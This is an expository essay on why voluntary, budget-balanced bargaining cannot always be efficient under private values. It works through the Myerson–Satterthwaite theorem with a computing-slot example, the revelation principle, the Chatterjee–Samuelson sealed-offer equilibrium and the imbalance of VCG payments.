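# Why voluntary side payments cannot always be efficient when values are private

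## Side payments, private values and four things one would want from them

A side payment is money or another reward that one agent gives another to change the other's behavior. Economists have argued since the 1960s about how far such payments can settle conflicts of interest. Since the 1970s, much of the argument has been about private information, where each agent alone knows what an outcome is worth to it.

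Suppose agent S holds a slot on a computing cluster that is worth s to it, and agent B has a job waiting and values the same slot at b. Each agent knows only its own value. The slot does the most good with whichever agent values it more, so B should get it when b exceeds s and S should keep it otherwise. Ideally, a payment scheme would always produce this outcome, both agents would join it willingly, and it would need no outside money. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under fairly mild conditions no such scheme exists. This is surprising because the problem almost disappears when both agents know both values.

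### When both agents know both numbers

Suppose s is 0.3 and b is 0.7, and both agents know this. The slot is worth 0.4 more to B than to S. Any price between 0.3 and 0.7 leaves both better off than no deal, and the price only determines how they split the 0.4. If s were 0.7 and b were 0.3, no price would suit both, and the slot would stay with S, who values it more. The initial owner doesn't affect who ends up with the slot. If B had owned it in the first example, S could not have offered enough to buy it.

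Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, made the general argument with the example of a cattle-raiser whose steers trample a farmer's crops. In the example, a third steer destroys another $3 of crops. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, he pays the farmer that $3. If it does not, the farmer will pay up to $3 to be rid of the steer, so the cattle-raiser gives up $3 by keeping it. The steer costs him the same under either rule, so he keeps the same number of steers.

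Coase claimed that if bargaining costs nothing and it is clear who holds which right, the parties will agree on the arrangement with the highest total value. They will do so whoever holds the right at the start, because that affects only who pays whom.

Other economists turned the claim into "the Coase theorem" but have never agreed on its wording. In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) counts dozens of statements of it, many inconsistent with one another. In the version he defends, rational agents who face no transaction costs reach an efficient allocation from any initial assignment of rights. They reach the *same* allocation from every assignment only if their utility functions also have a restricted form and each agent has enough wealth to pay what the rights are worth to it.

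Coase thought bargaining without transaction costs was very unrealistic. He wrote that a real transaction involves finding the other party, telling it what one wants, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that the other side keeps to it. None of these steps obviously covers a seller who doesn't want to admit that the slot is worth only 0.3 to it. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) proposed counting the incentive to conceal as a source of Coase's transaction costs. That seems a fair way to save the claim, but the claim then applies only to agents with nothing to hide from each other. It also leaves open whether easier negotiation, for instance between AI agents, would reduce the transaction costs that come from concealment.

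### Utility, types and mechanisms

The price cancels out of the calculation above because we assume that agents have *quasi-linear utility*, meaning that an agent's utility equals the value of the outcome to it plus the money it receives. If the slot changes hands at price p, S gains p − s and B gains b − p, so together they gain b − s, whatever p is. Since money transfers utility one for one between agents, only the outcome with the highest total value leaves no further mutually profitable deal. The assumption rules out income effects, so what B would pay for the slot cannot depend on how rich B is. It also makes the agents risk-neutral, so a half chance of gaining 0.4 is as good to them as 0.2 for certain.

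The numbers s and b are the agents' *private values*, or *types*. Each agent knows its own value and has only a probability distribution for the other's. If they make no deal, S keeps the slot and no money changes hands. This outcome is the *status quo*, the baseline for measuring gains.

Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 economics prize with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, gave a general definition of a bargaining procedure. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on that award describes his *mechanism* as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. For the slot, an outcome specifies who gets it and who pays what. The definition covers many procedures. For example, S might name a price that B can accept or reject, or both might submit sealed offers to a program that splits the difference. A week of haggling by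 e-mail is also a mechanism, provided a rule determines which exchanges of messages amount to a deal.

### The uniform case

To calculate gains and losses, one needs a distribution for the values. The standard choice, which Myerson and Satterthwaite use in their example, is to treat s and b as independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Every value in that range is then equally likely, and S learns nothing about b from knowing s.

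Suppose that somebody who could see both numbers always gave the slot to the right agent. The gain from trade would be b − s whenever b exceeds s, and zero otherwise. Its average is

∫₀¹ ∫₀ᵇ (b − s) ds db = ∫₀¹ (b²/2) db = 1/6.

The inner integral adds up the gains over all sellers with values below a given b, and the outer one adds up the results over all buyers. We can also get 1/6 by multiplying 1/2, the probability that b exceeds s, by 1/3, the average difference when it does. This figure is the *first best*, the most that S and B could gain on average from any way of allocating the slot.

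### The four requirements

*Ex post efficiency* means that the slot goes to the agent with the higher value for every pair of values. A fixed price of 1/2, which each agent can accept or decline, does not achieve this. Both agents accept when s is 0.3 and b is 0.7, but when s is 0.6 and b is 0.9, S declines and a gain of 0.3 is lost.

*Incentive compatibility* means that an agent does best by reporting its value truthfully. It comes in two strengths. In a *dominant-strategy* mechanism truth is the best report whatever the other agent says. The fixed price has this property: B should accept exactly when b is at least 1/2, and nothing it could learn about S would change that. *Bayesian* incentive compatibility asks for less. Truth need only be best on average, over the other agent's possible values, and on the supposition that the other agent is truthful. Write q(s, b) for the probability that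 the slot changes hands after reports s and b, and x(s, b) for the payment that S receives. Bayesian incentive compatibility for S is then the condition

E[x(s, b) − s·q(s, b)] ≥ E[x(s′, b) − s·q(s′, b)]

for every true value s and every false report s′, where E averages over b. Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility is the same inequality without the averaging, for each b separately. B faces the mirror image.

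*Individual rationality* means that no agent expects to lose by taking part, and whether a scheme satisfies it can depend on what the agents know at the time. Suppose B pays S a flat fee of 0.05 for the right to deal, after which the slot changes hands at 1/2 if both then agree. Before B knows b, the right to deal is worth 0.0625 to it on average, which is more than the fee, so the scheme is individually rational *ex ante*. Now suppose B learns that b is 0.4. It will never buy at 1/2, so it would lose the fee and prefers to stay out, as it would for any b below 0.6. The scheme therefore fails the *interim* test, which requires each agent to be willing to take part once it knows its own value but not the other's. If b is 0.9, B is willing to pay the fee because it expects a net gain of 0.15. But if s then turns out to be 0.8, S declines to sell and B has lost 0.05. The scheme therefore also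 fails the *ex post* test, which requires that no agent end up worse off, whatever the two values are. The fixed price without a fee passes it.

The right test depends on when an agent can still walk away. An agent usually knows its own values before negotiations begin, so Myerson and Satterthwaite impose the interim test. They state explicitly that they do not require the ex post test.

*Budget balance* is *strong* when payments sum to zero, so that S receives exactly what B pays. It is *weak* when the scheme never needs outside money but may have some left over, as when a broker charges B 0.6 and pays S 0.5. Suppose instead that whenever B's report is higher than S's, the broker pays S the amount B reported and charges B the amount S reported. Neither agent's report can affect its own price, so neither gains by lying, and the slot always goes to whoever values it more. But the broker loses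 money on every deal, so the scheme fails even weak balance. If S's value is 0.3 and B's is 0.7, for example, the broker collects 0.3 and pays out 0.7.

### Why both sides shade their offers

The obvious scheme without a broker is to split the difference. Both agents submit sealed offers, and if B's is at least as high as S's, B buys the slot from S at the midpoint of the two. This would be efficient, individually rational and strongly balanced if the offers were honest, but self-interested agents would not make honest offers.

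Suppose S's value is 0.3 and B is honest. If S asks 0.31 instead of 0.30, the midpoint rises by 0.005 in every deal that still goes through, which happens 69% of the time when b is uniform. S gains about 0.0035 on average from the higher price. It also loses the deals in which b lies between 0.30 and 0.31, but these are rare and were worth almost nothing to S, because the price would barely have covered its value. The expected loss is 0.000025. The Nobel Prize page gives the same argument for the sale of a piano, where the better price is a first-order gain and the forgone trade is only a second-order loss.

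So S raises its ask further. If B is honest, S's best ask is (1 + 2s)/3, or about 0.53, which makes its expected gain a third higher than if it asked honestly. B has a similar incentive to offer less than its value. If b is 0.7 and B expects S to be honest, its best offer is about 0.47. S's ask then exceeds B's offer, so there is no deal, although the slot is worth 0.4 more to B than to S.

Agents who expect each other to shade will shade somewhat less themselves. Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed this sealed-offer rule in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). For uniform values, they found an equilibrium, meaning that each agent's strategy is the best reply to the other's. S asks 2s/3 + 1/4 and B offers 2b/3 + 1/12, at least over the range of values where a deal is possible. Our pair now trades at 0.50, because S asks 0.45 and B offers 0.55. A pair with values of 0.4 and 0.6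 does not trade, because S asks about 0.52 and B offers about 0.48. In general, the slot changes hands only when b exceeds s by at least 1/4.

### The revelation principle

A cleverer procedure, with more rounds, deadlines or penalties for stalling, might do better. There are endless possible procedures, so nobody could check them one at a time. The *revelation principle*, which several researchers found independently in the 1970s, makes that unnecessary.

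1. Take any procedure at all, and any equilibrium of it. Each agent then has a strategy, which lays down what it does for every value it might have.
2. Replace the procedure with a mediator. Each agent tells the mediator its value in confidence. The mediator works out what an agent with that value would have done in the original procedure, does it on the agent's behalf, and carries out the result.
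3. Suppose S, at 0.3, could gain by telling the mediator 0.5. The mediator would then act as a seller at 0.5 acts. But S could have acted that way in the original procedure, and since its strategy was a best reply, doing so would not have paid. It does not pay now either.
4. Honest reports to the mediator are therefore an equilibrium, and they lead to the same outcomes and the same payments as the original procedure did.

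Myerson's summary of the revelation principle is that nobody can gain by lying to himself. A mechanism in which agents simply report their values is a *direct mechanism*. The principle is that whatever any procedure achieves in equilibrium, some incentive-compatible direct mechanism achieves too.

In the sealed-offer sale of the slot, the mediator shades the reported values for the parties. It turns reports of 0.3 and 0.7 into offers of 0.45 and 0.55 and announces a sale at 0.50. In terms of the reported values, the slot changes hands if b is at least s + 1/4, at a price of (s + b + 1/2)/3. Honesty is optimal under this rule only in the Bayesian sense. If S learned that b was 0.9 before reporting, it would claim 0.65 instead of 0.3 and raise the price from about 0.57 to about 0.68.

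Participants may even lie in the original procedure. In an example from Myerson, an object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $20 or $100 to the buyer, with all four combinations equally likely, and a mediator splits the difference between the reported values. Against an honest buyer, a $0 seller expects $30 from telling the truth and $45 from claiming $80. In one equilibrium, the seller always claims $80 and the buyer is honest. The equivalent honest mechanism ignores the seller's report, so the seller has no reason to lie, and sells at $90 whenever the buyer reports $100.

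One theorem can therefore cover every possible way of bargaining. To show that no procedure meets all four requirements, we only need to show that no incentive-compatible direct mechanism does. Such a mechanism is just a pair of functions, q and x, that satisfy inequalities like the one above.

The principle assumes a mediator that both agents trust to follow the rule. It also guarantees only that honesty is *an* equilibrium, and there may be worse ones. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) notes that the split-the-difference rule has infinitely many equilibria, some of which realise none of the gains. Neither limit weakens an impossibility result, because if S and B cannot always get the slot to the right agent with a perfectly trustworthy mediator and the best available equilibrium, they cannot do so with a less trustworthy mediator or a worse equilibrium.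 A third limit does matter, which is that the argument covers only agents in equilibrium. It does not apply to an S that names 0.3 out of honesty when asking for more would earn it more.

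## The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem and its proof

Because of the revelation principle, we only need to check schemes in which S and B report their values honestly to a mediator. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no such scheme can always get the slot to the right agent, given six premises:

1. S owns one indivisible good, and B is the only possible buyer.
2. S's value lies between s₀ and s₁, and B's between b₀ and b₁. The values are independent.
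3. Each value has a continuous probability density that is positive over its whole interval, and the two intervals overlap by more than a single point.
4. Both agents are risk-neutral and have quasi-linear utility.
5. Participation is voluntary in the interim sense, for every value an agent might have.
6. Nobody outside the deal puts in money.

Under these premises, no Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism is ex post efficient. Dominant-strategy mechanisms meet a stricter condition, so none of them is ex post efficient either. Another assumption is that neither agent can prove its value, so S can always behave as a seller with a higher value would.

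To prove the theorem, we calculate how much each agent must gain if it is to report its value honestly, add up these amounts, and compare the sum with the total surplus that trade creates.

### How much an agent must gain to stay honest

Let Q_S(s) be the probability that S sells when its value is s, averaged over B's possible values, and let U_S(s) be the gain S then expects. Compare a seller whose value is 0.30 with one whose value is 0.31. The 0.30 seller can report 0.31. It then sells exactly as often as the 0.31 seller and receives the same money, but each sale costs it 0.01 less. Honesty must therefore give it at least 0.01 × Q_S(0.31) more than the 0.31 seller gets, or it will lie. The 0.31 seller can also report 0.30, at an extra cost of 0.01 per sale, so it cannot be worse off than the 0.30 seller by more than 0.01 × Q_S(0.30). For any two values s < s′,

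(s′ − s)·Q_S(s) ≥ U_S(s) − U_S(s′) ≥ (s′ − s)·Q_S(s′).

This comparison assumes that s and b are independent, so a 0.30 seller who reports 0.31 faces the same distribution of buyers as a true 0.31 seller. That might not hold if s and b were correlated.

The inequalities imply that Q_S cannot rise with s, so sellers who value the slot more sell it less often, or at least no more often. They also fix how fast the expected gain changes. If we divide by s′ − s and let s′ approach s, the two bounds close in on each other, and U_S falls at the rate Q_S(s) at almost every value. Adding up these changes from s to the top of the interval gives

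U_S(s) = U_S(s₁) + ∫ Q_S(t) dt, with t running from s to s₁.

The integral is S's *information rent*, the gain that S must get on top of what the highest-value seller gets, because S could imitate the sellers above it. B's case is the mirror image, since a buyer can imitate the buyers below it. If Q_B(b) is the probability that B buys at value b, then

U_B(b) = U_B(b₀) + ∫ Q_B(t) dt, with t running from b₀ to b.

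Neither formula includes a price. Once the designer of a scheme has decided who trades with whom, the agents' expected gains depend only on how much the scheme gives the highest-value seller and the lowest-value buyer. Pricing rules, the number of rounds and penalties for stalling can then affect expected gains only by changing those two amounts.

### Why efficient trade costs too much

F_S(t) is the probability that S's value is at most t, and F_B(t) is the same probability for B. If the slot always goes to the agent who values it more, a seller with value t sells whenever b exceeds t, so Q_S(t) = 1 − F_B(t). A buyer with value t buys whenever s is below t, so Q_B(t) = F_S(t).

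In the uniform case, Q_S(t) is 1 − t. Suppose the highest-value seller gains nothing, which is the least it will accept. A seller with value 0.3 must then expect to gain (1 − 0.3)²/2 = 0.245. The average gain created by its trades is also 0.245, which we get by averaging b − 0.3 over all buyers and counting zero for those below 0.3. The seller must therefore receive, on average, the entire gain from its trades, and the same is true at every other value of s. Buyers must also receive the entire gain from their trades on average. For a buyer with value 0.7, this is 0.7²/2 = 0.245.

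So S and B must each receive the whole gain from trade. The gain averages 1/6, but the two rents together average 1/3, so the scheme runs an average deficit of 1/6.

The general proof works the same way. To find S's average rent, note that a given t enters the rent of every seller whose value is below t, and such sellers occur with probability F_S(t). The average is therefore the integral of F_S(t)·Q_S(t) over S's interval. B's average rent is the integral of (1 − F_B(t))·Q_B(t) over B's interval. With efficient trade, both integrands become the same function,

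F_S(t)·(1 − F_B(t)).

The average total gain from trade is also an integral of this function. When b exceeds s, the gain b − s is the length of the price range between them. A price t falls in that range with probability F_S(t)·(1 − F_B(t)), so integrating over all t gives the average gain. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, gets the same formula by integrating by parts.

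We can now compare the three integrals. S's rent covers S's interval, B's rent covers B's interval, and the gain covers the two intervals together. Where the intervals overlap, the rents count the same gain twice. They therefore exceed it by

D = ∫ (1 − F_B(t))·F_S(t) dt, with t running from b₀ to s₁.

D is positive because, at every t inside the overlap, s has some chance of being below t and b has some chance of being above it.

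If payments sum to zero, the agents' expected gains add up to the expected surplus from trade. The rents alone exceed that surplus by D, so U_S(s₁) + U_B(b₀) = −D. At least one of the highest-value seller and the lowest-value buyer therefore expects to lose and would refuse to take part.

### The minimum subsidy

D is also the smallest amount of outside money that would make an efficient scheme acceptable to everyone. If an outsider contributes K on average, the highest-value seller and the lowest-value buyer together expect K − D, so K must be at least D. In the uniform case,

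D = ∫₀¹ (1 − t)·t dt = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

This equals the entire first-best gain, so an outsider who wanted S and B to always trade efficiently would have to pay, on average, as much as their trade is worth.

The broker who pays S what B reported and charges B what S reported loses exactly this much on average, and no efficient scheme that S and B would always join loses less. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the minimum subsidy is the same whether the outsider pays a lump sum or varies the subsidy with the reports. Weak budget balance, which allows the scheme to run a surplus, would not help either, because any surplus would have to come out of the same gains. The same shortfall can also be derived from the payments in Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms.

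D depends on how far the intervals overlap. Since the integrand never exceeds 1, D cannot be larger than the width of the overlap. For example, if s is uniform between 0 and 0.55 and b is uniform between 0.45 and 1, trade is nearly always worthwhile and creates an average gain of about 0.45, but D is only about 0.08.

If the intervals do not overlap, there is no shortfall. Suppose S's value is never above 0.4 and B's is never below 0.6. Both always accept a price of 0.5, so the slot always goes to B and neither has a reason to lie. In the proof, the two rents cover separate ranges and leave out the stretch from 0.4 to 0.6, so 0.2 of the gain is left for S and B to share. If S's value is always above B's, trade is never efficient and no scheme is needed. The theorem therefore applies only when S and B do not know in advance whether a deal is worth making.

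### When the values have gaps

The theorem is false without the assumption of positive density over the whole interval. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample. The seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, with each value having probability 1/2. They trade at a price of 2 if both agree. Both agree only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, which is the only one of the four possible pairs for which trade is worthwhile. The scheme is efficient, voluntary, incentive-compatible and balanced, although the intervals from 1 to 4 and from 0 to 3 overlap.

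The proof fails at the step where s′ approaches s, because there is no seller between 1 and 4. The inequalities still hold for these two values, but since the seller at 1 sells half the time and the seller at 4 never sells, they allow the difference in expected gains to be anything from 0 to 1.5. A price of 2 makes the difference 0.5. The seller at 1 needs no rent, since imitating the seller at 4 would mean never selling.

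Bengt Holmström proved a similar result for dominant-strategy schemes in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (1979). If the possible preferences form a smoothly connected set, essentially only one family of payment rules makes honesty a dominant strategy under efficient choice. He also gave an example where other rules work because the set is not connected in this way.

Now suppose that S's value is very close to 1 or 4 in 99% of cases, and spread over the whole interval from 1 to 4 in the remaining 1%. Let B's value be very close to 0 or 3 in 99% of cases, and spread from 0 to 3 in the rest. Efficiency now requires a seller at 2.9 to sell to a buyer near 3, and that seller must get at least 2.9 per sale on average. A seller near 1 can imitate the seller at 2.9 and sell almost as often as before, so the seller near 1 must also get about 3 per sale. Likewise, a buyer near 3 can imitate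 a buyer at 1.1, so the scheme cannot charge that buyer much more than 1. Typical deals occur about a quarter of the time, and in each one the scheme must pay out about 3 and take in about 1. D is therefore about 1/2, as much as the entire gain from trade.

The minimum subsidy thus jumps from zero to about 1/2 as soon as the density is positive everywhere, however small it is. This happens because efficiency must hold for *every* pair of values, including pairs that almost never occur, and the terms set for sellers with rare values limit the terms that can be offered to sellers with common ones. But with the price still fixed at 2, the good ends up with the wrong agent only if S's value falls between 2 and 3 or B's between 1 and 2, which happens less than 2% of the time. The loss here is tiny, but the theorem does not give its size.

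Gaps between possible values do not always make efficient trade possible either. In Myerson's example, the object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $20 or $100 to the buyer, so trade is worthwhile for every pair except $80 and $20. The average gain is $35. If trade is efficient, the $80 seller sells half the time. The $0 seller can imitate the $80 seller and gain $80 more per sale, so its expected profit must be at least $40 higher. Since the seller's value is $0 half the time, the seller's average rent is at least $20. The $100 buyer can likewise imitate the $20 buyer, which adds at least another $20. The rents total at least $40, which exceeds the average gain by at least $5.

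The mediator can reduce the rents by sometimes refusing a deal. Suppose it allows trade between a $0 seller and a $20 buyer, or between an $80 seller and a $100 buyer, only with probability r. The rents fall to 40r dollars, while the average gain falls only to 25 + 10r dollars. The rents equal the gain at r = 5/6, which is the highest probability Myerson finds among plans that treat buyer and seller alike. One in six worthwhile deals then fails in each of these two cases, and the average gain falls from $35 to about $33.

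When values are discrete, efficient trade is sometimes possible. Manea and Maskin, in *Withholding and Damage in Bayesian Trade Mechanisms*, consider a buyer whose value is 1 or 4 and a seller whose value is 3 or some number v below 1, all equally likely. If v is 0.4, efficient trade would create 1.3 on average but require rents of 1.4. The best scheme then lets the low-value buyer and the low-value seller trade with probability 2/(2 + v), or about 0.83. If v is 0, the gains and the rents are both 1.5, so efficient trade is possible. Manea and Maskin cite Matsuo (1989) and Kos and Manea (2009) for characterisations of the discrete distributions that allow efficient trade.

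I find the result more convincing because of this exception. The reasoning about imitation still works when values come in small steps, because each seller still has a near neighbour to imitate. This answers the objection that positive density never strictly holds because real prices and values come in finite steps. Efficiency returns only when the gaps are in the right places and large enough to reduce the rents to the gains from trade.

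### The best that S and B can do

S and B cannot have all of the 1/6. In the uniform case, we can find the most they can have by working out what each possible deal adds to the gains and to the rents.

Suppose a scheme lets a seller with value s trade with a buyer with value b. The trade adds b − s to the gains. It also makes imitating this seller more attractive to every seller with a lower value, and such sellers occur with probability s. Likewise, it makes imitating this buyer more attractive to every buyer with a higher value, and such buyers occur with probability 1 − b. Weighted by how likely the pair is, the trade therefore adds s + 1 − b to the rents. If g = b − s, the trade adds g to the gains and 1 − g to the rents.

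A deal produces a surplus if its gap is above 1/2 and a shortfall if it is below. A gap of 0.8 leaves a surplus of 0.6, while our usual pair, with values of 0.3 and 0.7, creates a shortfall of 0.2. The scheme as a whole must at least break even, so the average gap among completed deals must be at least 1/2, but with efficient trade it is only 1/3. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that the 1/2 minimum applies under any bargaining rules, as long as the agents play an equilibrium and may refuse to take part.

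The best scheme spends the surplus from the wide-gap deals where it buys the most gain. Allowing a deal with a gap of 0.4 costs a shortfall of 0.2, or 0.5 per unit of gain. Allowing one with a gap of 0.1 costs 0.8, or 8 per unit of gain. So the scheme should admit deals in order of their gap, starting with the widest, and stop when the surplus runs out. The gap has density 1 − g when it is positive, because wide gaps are rarer than narrow ones. If the scheme allows every deal with a gap of at least c, its surplus is

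∫ (2g − 1)(1 − g) dg = (1 − c)²(4c − 1)/6, with g running from c to 1.

At c = 0, where all worthwhile deals go through, the formula gives −1/6, which is the minimum subsidy again. The surplus reaches zero at c = 1/4. The second-best rule is therefore to trade if and only if b exceeds s by at least 1/4, and the expected gain is

∫ g(1 − g) dg = 9/64, with g running from 1/4 to 1.

This is about 0.141, compared with a first best of about 0.167, so S and B can get 27/32 of the first best, or about 84%. But the slot changes hands in only 9/32 of all cases instead of 1/2, so nearly 44% of worthwhile deals fail. The failed deals are those with the smallest gaps between the two values, so losing them reduces the gain by only about 16%.

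For other distributions, Myerson and Satterthwaite use adjusted values in place of the true ones. With f_S and f_B for the densities, they raise S's value to s + α·F_S(s)/f_S(s), lower B's to b − α·(1 − F_B(b))/f_B(b), and allow trade when B's adjusted value is at least as high as S's. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the scheme gives to the rents. When α is 0, trade is efficient but the scheme runs a deficit, so the designer raises α until the scheme just breaks even. In the uniform case, it breaks even at α = 1/3, which gives the gap of 1/4. The method works if both adjusted values rise with the true values when α is 1, which holds for a wide class of distributions. For the rest, Myerson and Satterthwaite say that one can adapt a technique from Myerson's work on auctions.

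### Split the difference is already the best scheme

S and B can reach 9/64 with a simple procedure, the sealed-offer game from *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*. We can check that Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium offers, 2s/3 + 1/4 for S and 2b/3 + 1/12 for B, are best replies to each other.

Suppose S expects B to follow its formula. B's offers are then spread evenly, up to a maximum of 3/4. If S raises its ask a slightly, the price goes up by half the increase in every deal that survives, and these are the deals in which B offers between a and 3/4. S also loses the deals in which B's offer was only just high enough, and each of these was worth a − s. The two effects balance when

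(3/4 − a)/2 = a − s,

so a = 2s/3 + 1/4. B never sees an ask below 1/4, so its condition is (o − 1/4)/2 = b − o, where o is its offer. This gives o = 2b/3 + 1/12.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that the rules need a correction for extreme values. Under the formula, a seller with a value above 3/4 would ask less than the slot is worth to it, so it asks its true value instead. A buyer with a value below 1/4 likewise offers its true value. Neither ever trades, so the correction does not affect the outcome.

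With these offers, the game leads to the same trades as the second-best rule. A seller with value 1 and a buyer with value 0 never trade and gain nothing, so no money goes to avoidable rents. Therefore, if S and B can refuse to take part, no other bargaining game has an equilibrium with a higher average gain.

The two agents' shading is therefore useful because it prevents some deals, which keeps rents low enough for the gains from the remaining deals to cover them. If S's value is 0.3, its rent in this game is about 0.10, compared with 0.245 under efficient trade, because the sellers it could imitate now sell less often. A mediator might want to complete a failed deal between a seller at 0.4 and a buyer at 0.6, but if S and B expected this, they would change their offers from the start.

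This is a strong result for such a simple game, but Myerson and Satterthwaite prove it only for two values that are uniform on the same interval. It also concerns only one of the game's many equilibria.

A profit-seeking broker would restrict trade even more. Suppose S and B can trade only through a broker, who can keep any surplus. In the uniform case, the broker earns the most by allowing only trades that bring in more than the rents they leave to S and B, so b must exceed s by at least 1/2. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's version of the scheme, the broker charges B the amount s + 1/2 and pays S the amount b − 1/2. The total expected gain falls to half of the first best, or 1/12, of which the broker keeps half.

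### Earlier results

The most closely related result concerns public goods, which everyone shares, such as a bridge or a park. Laffont and Maskin (1979), in *A differentiable approach to expected utility maximizing mechanisms*, had already studied Bayesian incentive compatibility in that setting and shown that efficiency and individual rationality may be incompatible for a very general class of problems. Their argument assumes that the efficient amount of the public good changes smoothly with the agents' values. The slot violates this assumption because its efficient owner switches abruptly from S to B as b rises past s. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore needed a different proof, though they describe the two results as closely related. The Academy's survey credits both papers with the impossibility result for bilateral trade.

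The problem goes back to 1961, when Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, imagined a public agency that handled all sales of a commodity. Buyers and sellers would report how much they wanted to trade at each price, and the agency would work out the efficient quantities. To keep sellers honest, it would pay them more than the market price. For each unit, a seller would get the price that would have prevailed if that seller had stopped supplying at that unit. Buyers would pay less than the market price for a similar reason. No one could then gain directly from misreporting their own figures, but the agency would pay out more than it took in.

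Vickrey doubted that the scheme would ever be worth its cost, since raising public money is costly and distorts other choices. He looked for cheaper versions, but each seemed either to need outside information about the right price or to give people a reason to misreport again. Myerson and Satterthwaite credit him with showing that no scheme can make honesty a dominant strategy, be efficient and run without a subsidy. In the passage itself, he presents this more as an observation than as a proven result.

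In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed that a mechanism can be efficient and have balanced payments if it requires only the weaker, Bayesian form of honesty. However, some agents who already know their own values may expect to lose by joining the mechanism. The 1983 theorem shows that, for two agents and one indivisible good, no efficient mechanism with balanced payments can avoid this.

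## Why Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments do not balance

The broker who charges B what S reported and pays S what B reported loses money on every deal. Other payment rules also make honesty a dominant strategy while keeping the choice efficient, and some of them take in more than they pay out, but none balances for every pair of values. This failure would remain even if S and B had to take part, whereas the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem depends on their right to refuse.

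### The Groves family

Suppose a group has to choose one of several outcomes. Each agent reports what every outcome is worth to it, and the scheme picks the outcome with the highest total reported value. Agent i then receives

(the sum of the other agents' reported values for that outcome) − hᵢ,

where hᵢ can depend on the others' reports but not on i's own. If the result is negative, i pays.

Agent i's utility is its own value for the outcome plus this payment. That equals i's true value plus the others' reported values, minus hᵢ. If i reports honestly, the scheme picks the outcome that maximizes the sum of these values. A lie cannot raise this sum and does not change hᵢ, so i can do no better than to report honestly, whatever the others report.

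Levin (2009), in *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, derives the same payments differently, by requiring that agent i's report never change the total payoff of everyone else, including whoever runs the scheme. Agent i then bears the full effect of its report on the group's total payoff, so it gains from honesty exactly what the group gains.

The designer can still choose hᵢ, and usually sets it to the highest total value that the others could reach without i. Agent i then pays the amount by which its presence reduces the others' total value, and its utility is the amount it adds to the total for everyone. This is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. *Efficient Mechanism Design* (Krishna and Perry, 1998) describes how Theodore Groves's 1973 work generalised both Vickrey's auction and Edward Clarke's 1971 rule for public goods. If nobody owned the slot and S and B competed for it, the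 VCG mechanism would give it to the agent with the higher value, who would pay the lower value.

The broker's scheme also belongs to the family, with h_B = s and h_S = 0. If S keeps the slot, B receives s − s = 0 and S receives nothing. If B gets the slot, B pays s and S receives b.

### Why other payments do not work

For the slot, we can show directly that only payments in the family make honesty a dominant strategy. For any fixed report b by B, every report by S that leads to a sale must bring S the same payment, because otherwise S would always choose the best-paid one. The same applies to the reports that let S keep the slot. S must prefer to sell when its value is just below b and to keep the slot when its value is just above b, so the payment for selling must exceed the payment for keeping by exactly b. The designer can therefore choose only the payment for keeping the slot, which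 is −h_S(b).

The general theorems differ in how wide a range of valuations they require agents to be able to have. Green and Laffont (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved uniqueness for agents who might have any valuation at all, or at least any continuous one. Holmström's theorem shows that narrowing this range rarely allows other schemes, because uniqueness still holds if the set of possible valuations is smoothly connected. This means that a gradual change can turn any member of the set into any other without leaving the set. Convex sets, which contain every weighted average of any two members, meet this condition. Examples include the set of all concave quadratic valuations and the interval from 0 to 1 for the slot.

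His proof allows hᵢ to depend on i's report and follows that report along such a path. At every point on the path, honesty must maximize both the total value and the total value minus hᵢ, so the slope of hᵢ must be zero at almost every point. Since hᵢ also cannot jump, it is constant.

### Two agents cannot balance

Let V(s, b) be the highest total value, which for the slot is the larger of s and b. Under a Groves scheme, S's utility is V − h_S(b) and B's is V − h_B(s). If payments sum to zero, the two utilities must add up to V. Therefore

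V(s, b) = h_S(b) + h_B(s).

So balance requires V to split into a function of b plus a function of s. To test this, let s be 1 or 3 and b be 2 or 4. If V splits, then V(1, 4) + V(3, 2) must equal V(1, 2) + V(3, 4), because each sum contains h_B(1), h_B(3), h_S(2) and h_S(4) exactly once. But

max(1, 4) + max(3, 2) = 4 + 3 = 7,

max(1, 2) + max(3, 4) = 2 + 4 = 6.

Levin uses the same numbers and writes out the four budget equations, which together require 3 to equal 4. Dividing every value by ten puts the values between 0 and 1 and leaves the contradiction in place, so no Groves scheme balances in the uniform case.

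If S's only possible values were 1 and 3, and B's were 2 and 4, a scheme that is not a Groves scheme would balance. Suppose the slot changes hands at 2.5 whenever b exceeds s, and neither agent can refuse. A seller with value 3 loses 0.5 when B's value is 4, but reporting 1 would lead to the same sale at the same price. The other cases also give no reason to lie. This scheme works only because of the gaps between the values. The example with these four values therefore rules out balance only for Groves payments. To rule it out for all dominant-strategy schemes, we need Holmström's theorem and values that fill an interval.

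With n agents, balance requires V to be a sum of n functions, each leaving out a different agent's report. Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, express this as a condition on derivatives, so one can check whether balance is possible without having to construct the payments. They prove that balance is impossible when two agents choose the quantity of a public good and each can always shift that quantity slightly by changing its report.

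Three or more agents sometimes can. Suppose that a quantity K of a public good is worth θᵢK − K²/2 to agent i, who alone knows θᵢ. The best quantity is the average of the θs, and the total value is then

V = (θ₁ + … + θₙ)²/2n.

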